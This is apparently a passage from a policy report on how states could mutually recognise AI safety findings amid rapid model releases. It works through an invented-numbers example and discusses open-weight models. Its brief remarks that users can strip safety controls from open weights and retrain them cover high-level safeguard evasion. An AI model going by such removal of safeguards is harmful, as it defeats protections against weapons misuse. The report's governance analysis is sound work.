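| March | – | GPT-5.3 Instant (3), GPT-5.4 and 5.4 Pro (5), GPT-5.4 mini and nano (17) |
| April | Mythos Preview (7), Opus 4.7 (16) | GPT-5.5 and 5.5 Pro (24) |
| May | Opus 4.8 (28) | – |
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9), Sonnet 5 (30) | – |
| July | Opus 5 (24) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (9) |
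| August | – | GPT-5.6 Cyber (7) |
| September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1), Opus 5.5 (22), Sonnet 5.5 (28) | GPT-6 Astra (3), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22), GPT-6.1 Sol (29) |
| October | Haiku 5.5 (7) | GPT-6.1 Terra (26), GPT-6 Rosalind (30) |
| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9) | GPT-6 Cyber (5), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17) |

From September 1 to October 7 the two companies released nine models, three of them on September 22. The European Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most outside tests, so an institute that covered every release would have had several tests running at once. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a week after GPT-6 Sol. A finding about GPT-6 Sol would still have been of some use, because developers often keep selling old versions. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and planned to offer it until November 30, 2026.

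### New models, changed safeguards, new tools and silent changes

Some new models matter far more for weapons risk than others. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model with "critical" cybersecurity capability, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI also trains specialist models, including GPT-5.6 Cyber, which approved defenders can use to reproduce vulnerabilities and test attacks on systems with permission, and GPT-6 Rosalind, which approved organizations can use for biological research. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model is much less likely to add a dangerous ability.

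Safeguards can change while the model stays the same. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its filters sent requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic sold the same underlying model to selected defenders under the name Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity filters. It also planned a third version, without the biology and chemistry filters, for some biologists. The company said at launch that it hoped to narrow the filters because they also blocked harmless requests. A recognizing state would need a new test to know whether narrower filters still blocked dangerous requests.

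After the June suspension, Fable 5 came back with updated cybersecurity safeguards, according to the newsletter Smol AI, but kept its name. A finding about "Fable 5" from June 10 would therefore have described a different product from the one on sale in July.

A new tool can affect several models at once. On August 19 Anthropic released a tool that lets five models already on sale operate a web browser. On October 30 OpenAI began letting customers replace an AI agent's tools during a session. No institute can test every combination of models and tools that customers might assemble.

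A recognizing state would find it hardest to follow changes that alter what users get under the same model name. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT on January 10. It unintentionally shortened the "Extended" setting too, and restored it on February 4. A tester who used that setting during those 25 days might have underestimated the model. OpenAI also offers developers a model name, "chat-latest", that points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. The company introduced the name in May and had pointed it to a newer version four times by October 7.

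On September 25 OpenAI fixed a fault that had weakened image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and Luna since their release three days earlier, and recommended that affected customers rerun their evaluations. A state institute would need the same notice. Other changes need no new test, such as OpenAI's February update that made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for developers without altering its weights.

### A worked example with invented numbers

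This example uses invented numbers to show how a growing number of releases affects the three options. It does not estimate the real risk.

Suppose five developers release 50 versions a year. Two cross the weapons threshold, meaning they provide more weapons uplift than the partner states accept. The certifying state's laboratory can test 15 versions, which it picks at random, and it catches 90% of the dangerous ones it tests. The developers' own processes catch 80% of dangerous versions. A recognizing state wants to know how many dangerous versions it would wrongly accept in an average year.

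If it recognizes model findings, it accepts only versions that the laboratory has tested and cleared. Each of the two dangerous versions a year has a 30% chance of being in the sample, and the laboratory then has a 10% chance of missing the danger. The expected number of mistakes is 2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06 a year, or about one every 17 years. However, the 35 versions outside the sample get no recognition.

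If a country recognizes process certificates and all five developers hold one, it accepts every version the developers clear. The developers miss 20% of the dangerous versions. With two dangerous versions a year, the country would therefore accept an expected 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 a year, or one every two and a half years.

Under system recognition, the recognizing state accepts every version that neither the developer nor the certifying state stops. If the certifying state's laboratory makes errors independently of the developer, it has a 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% chance of catching a dangerous version that the developer missed. The expected number of dangerous versions accepted is then 2 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.29. If the certifying state just repeats the developer's judgment, it catches nothing extra and the figure rises to 0.4.

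Now suppose that releases and dangerous versions both double, while the laboratory can still test only 15 versions.

| | Model findings | Process certificates | System recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 versions, 2 dangerous: expected mistakes a year | 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.29 to 0.4 |
| Versions without recognition because nobody tested them | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 versions, 4 dangerous: expected mistakes a year | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.69 to 0.8 |
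| Versions without recognition because nobody tested them | 85 | 0 | 0 |

The figure for model findings stays at 0.06 because the laboratory still tests 15 versions, of which the same share is dangerous. For this option, the faster pace only adds untested versions. The figure for process certificates doubles because developers miss the same share of twice as many dangerous versions. The figure for system recognition more than doubles, from 0.29 to 0.69, because the laboratory prevents about 0.11 mistakes in both years, which is 27% of the developers' mistakes in the first year but only 13.5% in the second.

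Model findings look much safer than the alternatives, but only if the recognizing state is willing to block the other 35 versions or test them itself. If it blocks them, its citizens lose most of the year's releases, including many harmless ones. If it instead admits those the developer has cleared, and also requires the developer's clearance for the 15 tested versions, the expected number of dangerous versions on its market is 0.28 from the untested group and 0.012 from the tested group. The total, 0.29, is the same as under system recognition with independent errors.

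The average error rate can also hide one developer's poor record. If four developers each catch 90% of dangerous versions and the fifth catches 40%, the average is 80%. But if both dangerous versions come from the fifth developer, process certificates lead to 1.2 mistakes on average, instead of the 0.4 expected from an 80% catch rate. This is a reason to certify developers individually and to withdraw certificates quickly.

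The example also leaves out false alarms, which could keep useful models off the market, and silent changes, which would not appear among the 50 versions. It treats every dangerous version as equally harmful and independent of the others, but once a developer's best model has crossed a threshold, most of its successors will probably be above it too. The calculation also assumes that tests finish before release, that all the states agree on the threshold, and that the laboratory chooses versions at random, although a real laboratory would choose GPT-6 Astra over a bug fix.

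### Open-weight models

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains that anyone can run an open-weight model (one with published weights) on their own computers, remove its safety controls and train it further for a particular task. The developer can't control these changes, so users can turn one tested version into thousands of untested ones.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which the American center CAISSI wrote when it was called CAISI, shows how much a finding can cover. Z.ai published the model's weights on June 16. The center downloaded them, ran the model on its own servers and finished the assessment on July 8. One test, ExploitBench, measured how far a model could get in turning 41 known weaknesses in Chrome's JavaScript software into working attacks. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the possible points, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and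 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

Across all its hacking tests, the center judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. AISI found the same on its own narrow hacking tasks. Open weights make such agreement easy to check, because a third government needs suitable computers and tests but not the developer's permission.

The evidence on safeguards is weaker. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though the test measured how willingly and in how much detail the models answered, not whether the answers were correct. CAISI did not test a copy with the refusal training removed, so it calls its results on misuse a lower bound. A recognizing state should ask for a test of such a copy when the model is open-weight.

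A developer could also try to limit what an open-weight model knows. A Chinese developer, for example, could remove material about cyberattacks from the training data. This should last longer than a filter, because users would have to train the knowledge back in rather than switch the filter off. But the model might keep much of its hacking ability through its general programming skill, and a capable group with suitable data could try to restore the rest.

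The three options would deal with such a model in different ways:

- A model finding could cover the exact published weights. It could also include an attempt to restore the missing knowledge, which would show how much protection the removal offers. It would not cover a copy that somebody later trained on other material.
- A process certificate could confirm that the developer had removed the material it claimed to have removed and had compared the model with and without it. The certificate would bind the developer but not the people who download the model.
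- System recognition could make use of China's power to delay a release or act against companies in China that modify the model. A company that modified it in Brazil would be Brazil's responsibility.

All three options work best before a model's weights are public. TechInformed reports that American and British testers had Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, attack a simulated corporate network before Moonshot released the weights. The model completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released them under a license that allows almost any use. Two weeks may be too short for a government finding, since the American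 center did not finish assessing GLM-5.2 until 22 days after that model's release.

Open-weight models also limit how long a finding about a closed model is reassuring. According to The Decoder, AISI estimates that leading open models now take four to seven months to match the hacking ability of the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If a state accepts a closed model because its filters are strong, it may have only about half a year before an open model offers similar ability without reliable filters.

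### The eight cases side by side

| Case | Frequent updates | Reliance on self-assessment | Scrutiny between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and American model tests | Each version needs a new test | Low, though developers choose which version to provide | Parallel tests, but no formal examination of each other |
| Common Criteria | Each certificate covers one version; the certification body confirms minor changes | Moderate: developers analyze their own changes | Experts follow an evaluation, then reassess from time to time |
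| FDA software pilot and change plans | The regulator can approve planned changes in advance | High, but change plans set the tests and pass marks | None |
| AI developers' safety frameworks | Developers mostly decide when to reassess | High | None, though the European AI Office can inspect developers |
| EU–US medicine inspections | New batches need no new inspection | Moderate: manufacturers test each batch | Extensive: observed audits and full reports |
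| Aircraft approval | New or safety-critical features receive a deeper review | High: company staff can approve work for the regulator | Selective reviews of each other's approvals |
| AUKUS exemption | New products qualify unless they are on an excluded list | Moderate: exporters decide whether an item qualifies | Comparison of laws, plus joint approval of companies |
| Proposals to certify countries | National regulators handle them | Depends on national rules | An international body audits each state |

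No case combines fast updates with little self-assessment. Where products change often, regulators save time by letting the company judge its own changes, and they differ mainly in how closely they check those judgments. An AI agreement will probably have to rely on self-assessment too, but it can reserve independent tests for the changes most likely to be dangerous.

The table also shows that states can scrutinize each other closely without testing every product. The EU and the United States examine each other's medicine inspectors thoroughly and then leave most routine work to them. But those inspectors work under a shared standard, which AI testers do not yet have.

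### A combined design

A combined agreement would use each form of recognition for a different job. The partner states would first examine the certifying state's laws, testers and enforcement. If they recognized that system, its regulator would send independent auditors to developers and certify the ones with good processes. Routine updates from a certified developer would need no separate finding. The riskiest versions would need one before release, whatever the developer's record. These would include:

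- a model that is more capable than the developer's best assessed model
- a specialist model for hacking or biology
- a product with substantially weaker safeguards than the tested one
- an existing model with a tool that lets it do something new and dangerous
- a frontier model whose weights the developer intends to publish.

The agreement should define these categories by observable facts as far as possible. If the agreement required a finding only when the developer considered a version risky, a developer that overlooked a danger would not send that version for testing.

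If these rules raised each dangerous version's chance of reaching the laboratory from 30% to 80% in the invented example, the expected number of mistakes under the recognized system would fall from 0.29 to 2 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.11, with no more tests than before. If releases doubled and the chance fell to 40% because the laboratory was full, the expected number would rise to 0.51. Better selection therefore helps a lot, but the laboratory still needs enough capacity to test the versions selected.

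Judging by actual releases, the laboratory would soon reach capacity. By a rough count, Anthropic improved its best models on five dates in 2026. OpenAI did so about five times and also released three specialist models for hacking or biology. Even without counting changed safeguards and new tools, these two companies would use 13 of the 15 tests, leaving two for the three other developers.

States could solve part of this problem by dividing the work. If Britain tested one half of the list and Canada the other, each would gain findings it could not have produced alone. In the example where releases double, a second laboratory could restore the chance of a test to 80% and reduce the expected mistakes from 0.51 to 0.22. The laboratories would need common methods. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that standardized evaluations could support different regulatory approaches,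 whether testing is voluntary or compulsory. Each laboratory should also reserve a few tests for randomly chosen routine updates, because a dangerous change might not fit any category on the list.

The agreement should also settle what happens when its parts contradict each other. Suppose a certified developer clears a model and the laboratory then finds that it crosses the threshold. The laboratory's finding should override the developer's clearance, and the regulator should examine why the developer missed the danger. If the developer's process was at fault, the regulator should suspend the certificate and re-examine the developer's other recent releases. If partner states discovered that the regulator had known about the fault and done nothing, they would have reason to suspend recognition of the whole system.

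This design would cost more than any single form of recognition and would slow some releases, with most of the delay falling on a model like GPT-6 Astra. A routine successor like GPT-6.1 Sol could still come out a week after the previous version if the developer's tests found no new dangerous ability. Open weights would need a stricter deadline. The developer could not publish them until the partners had received the finding and had time to object, because the partners could not correct a mistake afterwards.
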